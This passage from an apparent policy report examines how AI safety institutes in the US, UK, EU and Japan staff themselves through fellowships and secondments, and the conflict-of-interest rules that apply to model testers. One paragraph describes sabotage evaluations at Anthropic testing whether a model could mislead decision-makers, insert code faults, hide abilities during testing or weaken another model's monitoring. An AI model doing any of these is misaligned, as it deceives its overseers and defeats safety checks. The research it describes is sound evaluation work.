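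Lipman's case is more troubling than most others because he had a direct tie to the donor while he worked for the government. The group's wider argument depends more on guesswork. The group suggested that six fellows at the Department of Energy could serve Schmidt's interests because he invested in clean-energy companies. A billionaire with investments in many industries will have some interest in the work of almost any technology office, and the group did not show that these fellows had made a decision that benefited him. Rachel Wallace, OSTP's former general counsel, did file a whistleblower complaint over the possible conflicts at OSTP.

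### The Senate inquiries

Grassley asked OSTP for a full list of its IPA assignees, their agreements, its correspondence with the federation and Schmidt's organisations, and the steps it took to check for conflicts. He set a deadline of 24 January 2023. COSSA, an association of social science societies, reported in *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows* that he wrote to ten departments, agencies and offices in all. It doubted that the inquiry would get far while Democrats controlled the Senate.

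In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened a second inquiry. He wrote to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission about staff who had helped carry out Biden's AI order. According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, the White House said that agencies had completed all the actions due under the order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that the agencies had made up the difference with fellows paid by outside groups.

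That was a reasonable question but weak evidence, since existing staff could also have done the work. In its announcement, the committee also described agencies hiring "Big Tech AI employees" through the IPA, which does not cover companies. Its more specific complaint was about donors, and it cited a March 2024 report that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was paying for fellows in AI posts at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments.

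Cruz gave the agencies until 15 July to answer. Axios wrote that a Republican victory in that year's Senate elections could lead to a long investigation. Republicans won the Senate and Cruz became the committee's chairman, but neither inquiry is known to have led to published findings against a fellow or a donor. When a newspaper returned to the subject in April 2026, it still relied on Cruz's 2024 letters, and his office did not answer its questions.

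Cui and colleagues called the attention "both warranted and confused". They agreed that people paid from outside should face scrutiny, but thought critics had treated very different jobs as the same. In their view, a conflict of interest is more worrying at an agency that awards grants than in a basic research post. An AI tester falls somewhere between the two, because testers award no money but produce findings that can help or harm a company.

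### The criticism of Horizon

Horizon became the subject of a similar dispute in October 2023, when Politico reported on its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of that foundation's money, and it had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, summarised Politico's findings that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI each had a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

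Critics feared that fellows from this network would draw Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules on the harm companies were already causing. They also objected that a donor with links to AI developers was paying people who could help to write the rules for those developers.

The IPA applies to federal agencies and does not list the offices of senators and representatives, although Lazzaro attributed the whole arrangement to it. Congress has its own ethics rules for fellows who work there but are paid by someone else. Reforming the IPA would therefore not affect the best-known Horizon placements.

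Zwetsloot answered the criticism in his interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had set up the fellowship as a trial, he said, but he had run it independently from the start. Horizon took no policy positions, and fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Its fundraising policy required it to refuse money from any donor who seemed to want a particular policy outcome. As for fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees were quite critical of the companies because of what they had seen there.

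These safeguards deal with direct instructions from a donor but do less about the selection of fellows. A donor doesn't need to instruct anyone if the programme already tends to attract people who share the donor's concerns. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for their views, and that its fellows and donors come from across the political spectrum.

Critics raised the subject again in 2025, this time over limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected Horizon to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and includes many people worried about AI catastrophes. Horizon's own profiles mentioned two fellows who had worked on export controls, one at a House committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that administers the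 controls. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips.

The newspaper asked Banks's office whether its fellow had helped shape the bill and received no answer. Banks may have wanted the bill anyway, since many politicians concerned about China support such controls. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about export controls and that some were sceptical of effective altruism.

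Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that no fellow should work on a policy in which the funder has an interest. Under that rule a Horizon fellow could hardly work on AI, because Horizon's largest known donors care about AI policy in general. A narrower rule could bar fellows from decisions about companies in which a major donor has invested, but it would work only if the host knew who the donors were and what they owned.

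Horizon depended heavily on Moskovitz's money in its early years. Open Philanthropy gave it about $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Zwetsloot had said that Open Philanthropy would become one of several funders, and Horizon did find others, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

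Horizon continued to place fellows despite the controversy. In 2025, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows it had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and federal departments. Horizon's new fellowship for executive-branch offices began under President Trump.

### A professor at the White House

A donor can also have an indirect interest in an assignment that the government pays for. Ben Buchanan, a professor at Georgetown University, joined the Biden White House on an IPA assignment. Jason Matheny, the founder of the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recruited him from there to work on AI policy. According to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the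 government reimbursed the university every month.

Open Philanthropy gave Buchanan's center at Georgetown $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding, but it did not fund the White House post. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China, which Anthropic supported. The newspaper reported that some people saw a conflict of interest in these connections.

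Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said he had worked on American leadership in AI for his entire career. The newspaper accepted that donors often support people who already agree with them, and it had no evidence that Moskovitz or Georgetown had told Buchanan what to do.

In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer removed his personal financial interest, but organisations he funds can still benefit if the shares rise, so it does not fully settle the concern about fellows and academics who depend on those organisations.

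### Guest researchers at NIST

NIST, the US center's parent agency, has long hosted guest researchers from universities, companies and other laboratories. A guest researcher works with NIST staff on a project that interests both organisations, under a written agreement, and does not become a federal employee. The home employer or a research grant often covers the salary. The host group at NIST agrees the project and assigns a staff member to oversee it.

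Because companies can take part in this route, an AI developer could in principle keep paying a researcher who works at the US center. The IPA and the Tech Force do not permit this. The arrangement would suit work on a shared technical problem, such as how to measure whether a test gives consistent results, but would be much less suitable for testing a competitor's unreleased model. The center's agreements with other developers might also forbid it to show their models to the researcher.

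Companies can work with NIST without moving anyone into its offices. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research, each organisation contributes staff time, equipment or data and keeps its own employees. NIST used these agreements for the consortium of companies, universities and other groups that it set up in 2024 to support the US center.

### Part-time academics at the UK institute

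Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Oxford, kept his post as an associate professor when he became research director of the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. He stayed on when the taskforce became the UK institute, and AISI's *Careers* page now lists him as a former research director. Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, has also served as a research director at the institute. He had previously combined academic work with a job at Google DeepMind.

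A professor with two posts can keep running a laboratory and supervising doctoral students while bringing the institute skills that it would struggle to hire full-time. The university and the institute might share the cost by having the university second the professor for part of each week and charge the institute for that time. Alternatively, the professor might work fewer hours for the university and sign a separate contract with the institute. The institute tells applicants that benefits may differ for people on secondments, consulting contracts and other working patterns, so it evidently allows several kinds of arrangement.

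A professor with a joint appointment at a government AI safety institute answers to the institute on the days spent there. The institute decides what the professor may see, which can include unreleased models. On university days, a professor who has learned of a weakness in one of these models may supervise a student who is looking for the same kind of weakness in public models. The professor cannot tell the student about it, but may find it hard to keep that knowledge from influencing their advice. The university and the institute should agree in advance which projects the professor must avoid and who checks papers before publication.

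A part-time professor can have ties to AI companies too. Universities accept research money and computing power from these companies, and a professor's students may want jobs there. An institute that asks only about salary and shares could miss these ties.

### Academics in AI companies

Professors can also spend time inside AI companies, where they get models, computing power and engineering help that few universities can afford. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, took an extended sabbatical at Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 before returning to the university. There he led a team that designed tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models. In its 2024 work on sabotage, the team examined whether a model could mislead people making decisions, slip faults into code, hide its abilities during testing or weaken the monitoring of another model.

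An AI company that hosts a professor on sabbatical usually chooses the visitor, directs the work and controls access to its models. It normally keeps the right to review what the visitor publishes about its confidential work. The university may pay part of the professor's normal salary, or none if the professor takes unpaid leave and joins the company's payroll. The professor gains experience that is hard to get elsewhere, and the university gets back someone who understands how a developer tests its systems.

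Some researchers hold company and university jobs at the same time for years. Yann LeCun remained a professor at New York University after Facebook hired him to lead its AI research in 2013, and Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for about a decade. A company researcher may instead hold an unpaid or part-time university title, teach a course and help supervise students. The company usually remains the main employer, and the university decides what the researcher teaches and which students they supervise.

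Universities limit these arrangements to protect teaching and research. Stanford, for instance, lets full-time faculty do up to 13 days of outside consulting per academic quarter, or about one day a week. A professor spending half of each week at a company would exceed that limit and would normally need leave or a reduced appointment. Universities also commonly require professors to report outside jobs and financial interests, and to keep students' work separate from the company's.

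A professor who received company shares during a sabbatical might still hold them when joining a government institute. If the institute checked only the professor's current employer, it would mistake the professor for an independent academic.

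## Secondments in the EU and Japan, and exchanges between institutes

The European Commission and Japan's AI Safety Institute both take people on secondment. The Commission, the EU's executive, borrows staff almost entirely from public bodies, while Japan's institute also asks companies to lend it staff. The institute's first head has kept a senior job at an insurance group. Several governments have also announced plans for their institutes to exchange staff.

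### Who can be a seconded national expert

The European Commission calls its secondees "seconded national experts" (SNEs). Its *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008) sets their terms, and it still governed new secondments in early 2026, according to the Commission's *SNE recruitment* (2026).

An expert normally comes from a national, regional or local authority, or from an intergovernmental organisation. They need at least three years' relevant experience and must have worked for their home employer for at least 12 months, compared with 90 days for an assignment under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The home employer must keep them on its staff throughout the secondment. If that job ends, the Commission can end the secondment without notice.

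The Commission excluded most other employers so that its "independence is not compromised by private interests". It allows three exceptions:

- The head of the personnel department can approve an expert from an independent university or research organisation that does not distribute profits.
- The same official can approve one from a body that is in practice part of the public sector. The law must have created the body, most of its money must be public, and less than half its activity can compete with other organisations.
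- The commissioner in charge of personnel can "exceptionally" accept an employer that fails one or more of these tests, and must report regularly on the use of this power.

A machine-learning researcher at a public university could therefore be seconded with approval, but an engineer at an AI company normally could not. The third exception is worded broadly enough to include a company, but the preamble to the rules mentions only public bodies and non-profit research, so a company would struggle to argue that it qualifies.

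### Pay, length and limits on the work

The home employer keeps paying the expert's salary, pension and social security. The Commission usually adds an allowance for living costs, which it does not regard as pay. In January 2009 the allowance in Brussels was €119.39 a day, including weekends and holidays, plus up to €673.67 a month depending on distance. A researcher whose laboratory was 900 km from Brussels would have received €3,581.70 in daily allowances over a 30-day month and €358.14 for distance, a total of about €3,940. The rates have since changed in line with EU officials' pay.

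The Commission's allowance does not depend on salary, so the home employer bears the extra cost of a more highly paid specialist. On a "cost-free" secondment, the Commission pays no allowance and covers only expenses that arise from the work.

A first secondment lasts between six months and two years. The Commission can extend it to four years or, in exceptional cases, to six. Someone who has served four years or more must then wait six years before another secondment, compared with the 12 months that US assignees must spend back at their home employer.

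National experts assist the Commission's staff and cannot hold middle or senior management posts, even when standing in for their manager. They cannot negotiate for the Commission on their own or commit it to anything. At outside meetings, they normally join a delegation or attend as observers. Only the Commission can approve the results of their work and sign any resulting documents. For example, an expert could analyse a developer's safety tests but could not issue the official finding.

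Before the secondment starts, the expert and the home employer must confirm in writing that they know of no conflict with the planned duties. Experts cannot keep shares in companies under the Commission's authority if those shares might impair their independence. They take instructions only from the Commission. They can have up to two days of special leave a year to visit their home employer if it asks.

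These rules guard well against testers being paid by a developer, but a government can also have a stake in a developer. A ministry promoting its country's leading AI company may want the Commission to treat that company leniently, and an expert seconded from that ministry will normally return to it.

### How the EU AI Office has used national experts

The EU AI Office opened in 2024 as part of the Commission. Unlike the UK institute, it is a regulator and enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

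In May 2024 the Commission asked member states for 20 national experts for the new office: six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists (Charalambous, 2024). The posts all came with allowances and lasted one year at first, with extensions of up to four years. Candidates had to apply through their country's permanent representation (its embassy to the EU).

The letter records what the office wanted, but not how many experts it got. Recruitment may have been slow for at least one later post. In late 2025 the European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025) advertised a two-year job in the directorate that houses the office, to start in the first quarter of 2026. The Commission advertised the same post again on 12 December and moved the start to the second quarter. Either a shortage of suitable candidates or an administrative problem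 could explain the delay.

The EU AI Office (2026) invited applications in July for contract staff, whom the Commission employs and pays itself. Company researchers could apply, but they would join as Commission employees rather than as secondees from their companies.

### Japan's institute and its host agency

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public bodies take part, and the staff work in a secretariat inside one of those bodies, the Innovation Platform Agency (IPA). Until recently, the agency's English name was the Information-technology Promotion Agency. A secondment to "IPA" in a Japanese document is to this agency, and is unrelated to "IPA assignments" under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

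The institute is small. J-AISI's guide to recruitment and secondment, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), lists 35 staff, 20 of them full-time. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan by Japan's Cabinet Office to strengthen the institute, counted 31 people in April 2026, including some who also had jobs at the host agency or at RIKEN, a national research institute.

### A head with a company job

Akiko Murakami has led the institute since it opened and was still its executive director on 1 July 2026. She worked on AI at IBM before moving in 2021 to Sompo Japan, an insurance company, where she became chief data officer. A July presentation by J-AISI (2026) lists her as still holding that post and as group chief data officer of the parent company, Sompo Holdings, a role she took up in 2025 while running the institute.

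Murakami therefore did not take leave from the company. The institute's guide describes her as holding both jobs at once, but its official profiles of her do not give her hours, her pay or the matters she must stay out of. They also do not show whether Sompo seconded her or the host agency appointed her directly.

An insurer does not build the most advanced AI models, so her position raises fewer problems than it would if she were an executive at OpenAI or Google. But insurers use AI and have an interest in the rules for it, and the institute plans to write safety guidelines and tests for particular industries, including finance. A clear public statement of her recusals would resolve much of the concern.

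One of her deputies, Kenji Hiramoto, also divides his time; his other post is at the host agency. Another deputy, Suguru Nishimura, is a former communications ministry official who works only for the institute.

### What Japan offers companies

A company that lends someone to the institute signs a secondment contract with the host agency, which pays the company a salary based on the agency's own pay scale. If the employee normally earns more, the company presumably covers the difference, as a UK company does when a department repays only part of a secondee's pay.

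Most secondees work full-time at the institute and spend one day a month back at their company, where they report on their work and ask what the company needs. Highly specialised people can instead work there two or three days a week. The institute also pays some outside experts by the hour and invites others to join its working groups unpaid.

The guide is unusually explicit about what companies get in return. Their employees gain skills, and the companies can suggest projects and receive the latest information, as far as confidentiality rules allow. The institute also gives them priority when they want a seminar speaker. A company can still bid for the institute's contracts, except those for work in which its secondee is directly involved.

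These terms suit an institute that mainly writes guidance. In its plan, the Cabinet Office judged that the institute had produced only guides for businesses because it lacked the people and equipment to test models itself. But the government now wants it to assess the most advanced models for dangerous uses, including new products from companies that have cooperation agreements with it. The monthly visits would then carry a greater risk of leaks between rival developers. The Cabinet Office calls for tighter control of information, with security clearances, as the institute takes on this work.

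Japan's cooperation with developers has not depended on secondments. Anthropic signed an agreement with J-AISI in October 2025 to share information and develop tests. The institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) announced a similar agreement with OpenAI on 29 May, covering safety tests and cybersecurity.

### Officials and direct hires

In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered Japan's AI safety institute to expand to 200 people, to match the UK institute, with staff from every ministry, from industry and from universities. The Cabinet Office set interim targets of 60 people within about a year and 100 within three years.

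To help reach the first target, it asked ministries to send 13 officials for one or two years, starting between April and about July 2026. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as healthcare and robotics, three on security, three on administration, one on relations with foreign institutes and one on a survey of how people use AI. These are planned numbers, which the ministries were still negotiating in April.

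IPA, the host agency, can also hire specialists directly. Its staff rule *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構特定任期付職員（AIセーフティ・インスティテュート専門職）に関する規程* (2026) took effect in March and allows contracts of up to five years, at ¥9 million to ¥20.55 million a year. The agency's president can set a different salary in special cases. The UK institute's temporary appointments normally last two years at most, so Japan can offer specialists longer temporary contracts.

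### How the terms compare

The table sets the EU and Japanese arrangements beside the closest US and UK ones.

| Route | Who employs the person? | Who pays? | Who directs the work? | Where does the person go afterwards? | Can AI companies send staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU seconded national expert | Home employer | Home employer, usually with a living allowance from the Commission | Commission | Back to the home employer | Only by rare exception |
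| Secondment to Japan's institute | Home employer, though the host agency also treats the person as its staff | Host agency pays the home employer a set salary | The institute | Back to the home employer, or to a new job | Yes |
| US detail under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Home employer | Home employer, agency or both | Host agency | Back to the home employer | No |
| US Tech Force manager on leave | Host agency, with the company job on hold | Host agency | Host agency | Back to the company | Yes |
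| UK secondment | Home employer | Home employer, usually with repayment by the department | Host department | Back to the home employer | Yes |

### Exchanges between institutes

In April 2024, the US and UK governments signed a memorandum on testing advanced AI. They announced that their institutes would carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model and explore personnel exchanges. The next month, the UK and Canada announced a partnership meant to open secondment routes between them. A wider technology agreement between the US and UK in September 2025 again included talent exchanges between their institutes among its aims.

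A promise to explore exchanges is weaker than a scheme with funded posts, and it does not prove that anyone has moved. The two institutes must also still find a legal route for each person.

Exchanges between institutes could be difficult. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act does not cover foreign governments, so the UK institute could not use it to send a researcher to the US center. A guest researcher agreement with NIST would fit better, because the UK could keep paying the researcher. But many of the UK institute's temporary specialists cannot go on outward secondments, because they were not hired through fair and open competition. The EU scheme is no easier for British, American or Japanese researchers to join. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) opened one of the AI Office's first posts only to member states, and the general rules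 require special permission for most other nationalities.

Access to models is another obstacle. Developers share unreleased models with a particular institute on agreed terms, which may not cover a visitor from abroad. When the UK institute temporarily lost access to new models in September 2026, a British researcher on exchange at the US center might have been able to use models that colleagues in London could not yet see.

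Institutes can work together without moving staff. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK coordinates, has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. J-AISI describes its activities as technical workshops, bilateral meetings and meetings of directors. Members have also run joint tests, which Japan leads. These let researchers compare methods while staying at their own institutes, under their own employers' rules.

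## Conflict-of-interest rules during and after an assignment

A researcher on leave from a company to work for the US government can commit a crime by testing that company's model. The UK has no equivalent statute, so the host department decides which work the researcher must avoid. The UK can be stricter after the assignment. It can ask a former official to delay or decline a new job, while US law lets almost anyone return to a company immediately but limits what they may say to the government on its behalf.

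### Four kinds of conflict

Company researchers on assignment can have four kinds of conflict of interest, and a measure that removes one may do nothing about the others.

Shares are the easiest to see. A researcher can sell those she owns, but not units that have yet to vest.

Having a job to return to creates a separate conflict of interest for a secondee. Her home employer will decide her next project, promotion and bonus, perhaps soon after reading her report on its model.

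A financial disclosure form would not reveal biases that come from a tester's past work or friendships. She may have helped to build the safeguard she is now trying to break, or may not want to embarrass the friends who did. A tester who left the company after a quarrel may instead be too harsh.

The last conflict is knowledge carried home, such as how a rival's unreleased model fails. It grows during the assignment and outlasts it.

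### US law during the assignment

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter in which they have a financial interest. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful breach, and the government can also seek fines.

The statute covers anyone who takes part "personally and substantially", which includes giving advice or making a recommendation. A junior tester cannot avoid it by having a manager sign the report.

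The conflict-of-interest rule applies only to a "particular matter". This term covers a contract or test agreement with one company, as well as a rule aimed at a small, identifiable group, such as the developers of the largest AI models. It does not cover a broad policy that affects many different interests, such as a national plan for science education. The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest, so an effect that depends on a long chain of guesses does not count.

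Section 208 treats certain other parties' interests as the official's own, including those of a spouse or minor child, any organisation that employs the official, and any organisation with which the official has an arrangement about a future job. A researcher on leave from an AI company therefore has a conflict whenever the company has a financial interest in a matter she works on, even if she has sold all her shares.

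The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the detailed federal rules, exempts diversified investment funds and small holdings in publicly traded companies. The long-standing limit for such shares is $15,000 for matters that involve a specific company. For matters that affect a whole group of companies, it is $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all of them together. An experienced engineer may have thousands of shares, but at $200 a share, $15,000 covers only 75. Shares in a privately held developer are not exempt, whatever their value.

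Another exemption lets someone on leave from a university work on a general matter that affects the university, provided it has no special effect on that institution. A professor on leave could therefore help write guidance for all university AI laboratories. Company employees on leave have no such exemption.

The official who appointed an employee can waive the conflict-of-interest rule in writing. The employee must first disclose the interest in full, and the official must find that it is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the work. That finding would be hard to justify for someone who planned to return to the company whose model she was testing. Members of federal advisory committees face a looser test, under which the government's need for their help can outweigh the conflict.

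Under a separate impartiality regulation, employees must stay out of a matter if an employer they left within the past year is a party to it and a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt their impartiality. If a researcher resigned from a developer and sold her shares, section 208 would probably not bar her from testing that developer's models, but she would still need her agency's permission to do so in the year after she resigned. The agency can give permission if the government's interest in her participation outweighs the doubt about her impartiality.

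The bar lasts two years if an employee's former employer gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning she might join the government. Payments under an established company plan do not count. Under the regulation, employees are also encouraged to raise other circumstances that might call their impartiality into question. A close friendship with the team that built a model could be one, but the employee has to bring it up.

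**Representing others.** Section 205 bars federal employees from acting for someone else before a federal agency or court, even unpaid, in matters that involve the government. Section 203 bars them from taking money for such work, including a share of what a colleague earns from it. An engineer on leave from her company to work in government could not join the company's call with another department about an export licence. Shares that vest during government service fall instead under the ban on outside pay in section 209.

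### Who the US rules cover

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) expressly treats an assignee on detail as a federal employee under sections 203, 205, 207 and 208, and the impartiality rule also applies. Cui and colleagues accept that there is reason for concern when people serve in government while employed by an outside body. Section 208 addresses part of that concern by treating the university's financial interests as the assignee's own.

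Company staff on leave have no special status because the agency hires them directly, so all the same rules apply to them. Part-time advisers who serve no more than 130 days in a year count as "special government employees". Sections 203 and 205 restrict these advisers less, mainly in matters they have worked on, but section 208 applies to them in full.

A guest researcher at NIST is usually outside all of these statutes, because a guest has no federal appointment and so is not a federal employee. Lack of pay alone would not exempt the guest, since an unpaid official can still be a federal employee. The guest's written agreement therefore has to set the limits on conflicts and confidentiality that the law sets for employees. An agency that gave a guest an official's duties under a federal supervisor would risk a dispute over whether the guest was really an employee.

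### US limits after the assignment

Section 207 restricts what former federal employees can say to the government for someone else. It does not stop them from taking a job.

The longest restriction permanently bars former employees from contacting the government to influence a matter between it and a specific party if they worked on that matter personally and substantially. A tester who examined her company's model under a waiver could go back to the company the next day, but could not later argue with the center about that test. She could still help colleagues prepare the argument if she did not present it herself.

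A two-year restriction covers matters that were under a person's official responsibility in their last year of service, even if they did no work on them. It mostly affects managers. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on contacting their old department to influence almost any matter. This one-year ban depends on pay, so it would not normally apply to a Tech Force recruit at GS-14.

Two exceptions matter for researchers. Former officials can give an agency purely scientific or technical information if they follow its procedures, so a tester who has returned to their employer could still explain a software fault. The one-year ban does not apply to someone who contacts the department on behalf of a university employer.

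These rules do not protect a rival's secrets once a researcher returns to their company. A separate statute, section 1905, punishes federal employees who disclose trade secrets, and it covers IPA assignees on detail. It offers much less protection against a person quietly using what they remember. A center that shared one developer's model with another developer's employee would need a strict confidentiality agreement and would have trouble detecting a breach.

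### UK rules during the assignment

UK civil servants must tell their department about any business interests or shares that they could benefit through their official position. The department can then tell them to sell the shares, keep them or stay out of certain work. The UK sets no fixed value below which it considers a holding harmless.

The Civil Service Code sets the standard for those decisions. As quoted in the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, it requires officials to decide matters on the merits, and forbids them from using information from their job to further private interests and from favouring particular organisations without justification. These principles cover loyalty to colleagues more naturally than a statute about money does, but they give little help with borderline cases.

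Assessment of a secondee's conflicts of interest should begin before the secondee arrives. Civil Service Careers tells applicants that the department and the home employer will both want to be confident that a secondment avoids conflicts, whether from the employer or from the applicant's outside interests. The employer is poorly placed to judge this because it may be the source of the conflict.

Confidentiality duties continue after the job ends. Cabinet Office guidance lets former officials use skills and experience gained in government, but not privileged information. This distinction is hard to apply to model testing. Practice at breaking safeguards is a skill, while the exact prompt that broke a rival's unreleased model is privileged information. But a tester may also leave with a strong sense that a certain kind of attack works on most developers' models, which could count as either.

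### The Business Appointment Rules

The Business Appointment Rules govern the jobs people take after leaving the civil service. They apply to fixed-term staff as well as permanent ones, so they cover the UK institute's temporary appointees. How strict the rules are depends on the person's grade.

| Grade on leaving | How long the rules apply | When the person must apply | Who decides | Is the decision published? |
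|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretary or pay band 3 (director general) | Two years | For every new job | Usually the prime minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice | Usually |
| Pay bands 1 and 2 (deputy director and director) | Two years | If the job meets one of seven triggers | The department | Yes, in summary |
| Below the senior civil service | Normally one year | If the job meets one of seven triggers | The department | Not as a rule |

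Several of the seven triggers would apply to a model tester who wanted to join a developer, including any official dealings with the new employer in the last two years and access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. The tester should not accept or announce the job until the department has approved it.

The department can approve the job outright or attach conditions for up to two years, such as a waiting period, a lobbying ban or a bar on some kinds of work. It can also advise that the job is unsuitable. According to Cabinet Office guidance, when a person has seen commercially sensitive information, "it is not always possible to mitigate the associated risks".

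If one of the most senior officials breaches the rules, the consequence under the guidance is that the Commission reports the breach on its website and in its annual report. US officials who break section 207 can go to prison.

#### The change of October 2025

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) used to advise on jobs for former ministers and the most senior officials. On 13 October 2025 the government transferred the committee's work on officials to the Civil Service Commission and its work on ministers to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules*. The Commission now oversees both how outsiders enter the civil service by exception and which jobs the most senior officials take after leaving it.

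The Civil Service Commission's remit over former senior officials is wide enough to cover part-time advisory roles. Michael Potter, a former Government Chief Digital Officer who left in November 2024, needed its advice on such a role with UKAI, an AI trade body. Departments still decide the cases of less senior staff, who include most model testers. The Civil Service Commission (2025) told departments that it would send details of audits of how they apply the rules. Those audits could matter more for AI researchers than the end of ACOBA, because they may cover unpublished decisions.

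#### What DSIT has required

DSIT set very different conditions for two officials who joined Anthropic in 2025. Both moves were permanent, but a temporary appointee would face the same rules.

Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy at DSIT, left on 28 February and started in Anthropic's external affairs team 18 days later. DSIT immediately took her off live policy discussions and barred her from dealing with the UK government for three months after she left. For a year she could not lobby for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular, but she could work on every part of a recent agreement between Anthropic and the government.

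James Lowe, DSIT's head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. DSIT told him to stay out of commercial discussions involving the company while he remained an official, to use no privileged information and to keep checking the rules. It did not impose a waiting period or a lobbying ban.

The difference makes sense if the main danger is lobbying, since an engineer is less likely than a policy specialist to press the government for favours. In model testing, the greater danger is misuse of information, and an engineer may have more of it. DSIT relied on the same promise from both to prevent such misuse.

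DSIT applied similar terms when Liam Wilkinson, its head of AI incubation, moved to the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. He joined 13 days after leaving DSIT in March 2026, under a one-year lobbying ban that DSIT (2026) published that June.

#### Going back to the home employer

The rules are poorly suited to people returning to their home employer after a secondment into the civil service. They require people to seek approval before accepting a new job, but a secondee is going back to an existing one. The list of people who must apply includes civil servants seconded to other organisations but does not mention people seconded into the civil service. The civil service's template contract fills much of this gap by requiring inward secondees to follow the rules, but the department and the home employer can agree different terms.

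The guidance clearly covers a fixed-term appointee on leave from a developer, who would need approval to go back if the return met a trigger. It treats a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor, because the person had experience of the field before joining the government. That is reasonable for general expertise, but it is a poor reason to worry less about a tester who has seen rivals' models, since she did not have that information when she arrived.

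An academic who returns to a university can use a shorter application form under the guidance, which classifies teaching and research posts as lower risk.

### One researcher under both systems

Suppose a researcher works for a developer and owns $400,000 of its shares. She takes unpaid leave to join a government testing team for a year and intends to go back. In the US, the agency would hire her; in the UK, the institute would give her a temporary appointment.

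| Task | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Test her own company's model | A crime without a waiver, if the result would directly affect the company | No specific criminal bar, but the department should keep her off the test |
| Test a rival's model | Depends on how directly the result would affect her company | The department decides, and the work can trigger a review of her return |
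| Help to write a standard for AI developers | Barred without a waiver if it would directly affect a small group that includes her company | Probably allowed, if she declares her interest and someone else makes the decisions |

Her own company's model is the clearest case. A finding that the model helps people make weapons could delay its release or put off customers, so a US ethics official would very probably tell her not to work on it. Selling her shares would not change this, because her employer's interest counts as hers. In the UK, her manager should reach the same decision under the Civil Service Code.

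It is harder to judge whether a secondee from an AI company may test a rival's model. In the US, section 208 would plainly apply if her company and the rival were competing for a contract and the test would decide who won it. In a routine test, a poor result for the rival might help her company only a little or not at all, and a lawyer could argue that the effect is too speculative for the section to apply. The rival may settle the matter first by refusing to share its model with her. In the UK, she could probably take part if the department and the rival agreed, but she would then know the rival's secrets when she applied to return to her company.

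Whether section 208 applies to her work on the standard depends on the standard's scope. Advice on safe software for all businesses would affect so many interests that section 208 would probably not apply. A standard that only five or six developers had to meet would affect a small group, and even a voluntary standard might do so if customers demanded compliance. She could not rely on the exemption for small holdings, because her holding is too large and the exemption does not cover her employer's interest.

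Suppose an AI company employee takes a temporary assignment at a government agency, on a team with ten projects that year: two tests of her company's models, six tests of rivals' models, one standard for leading developers and one study of whether tests give consistent results. If the agency excludes her from the standard and the tests of her company's models, she has seven projects left. If it also excludes her from tests of rivals' models, she has one. Whether the assignment is worthwhile therefore depends on whether she can work on rivals' models, and the agency should decide this before hiring her.

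Even a project to develop a new way of measuring a model's faults needs some care, since the method may favour one developer's design. A secondee from an AI company also cannot advise the colleagues who test her company's model, even informally, because advice counts as taking part.

### The Tony Blair Institute secondment

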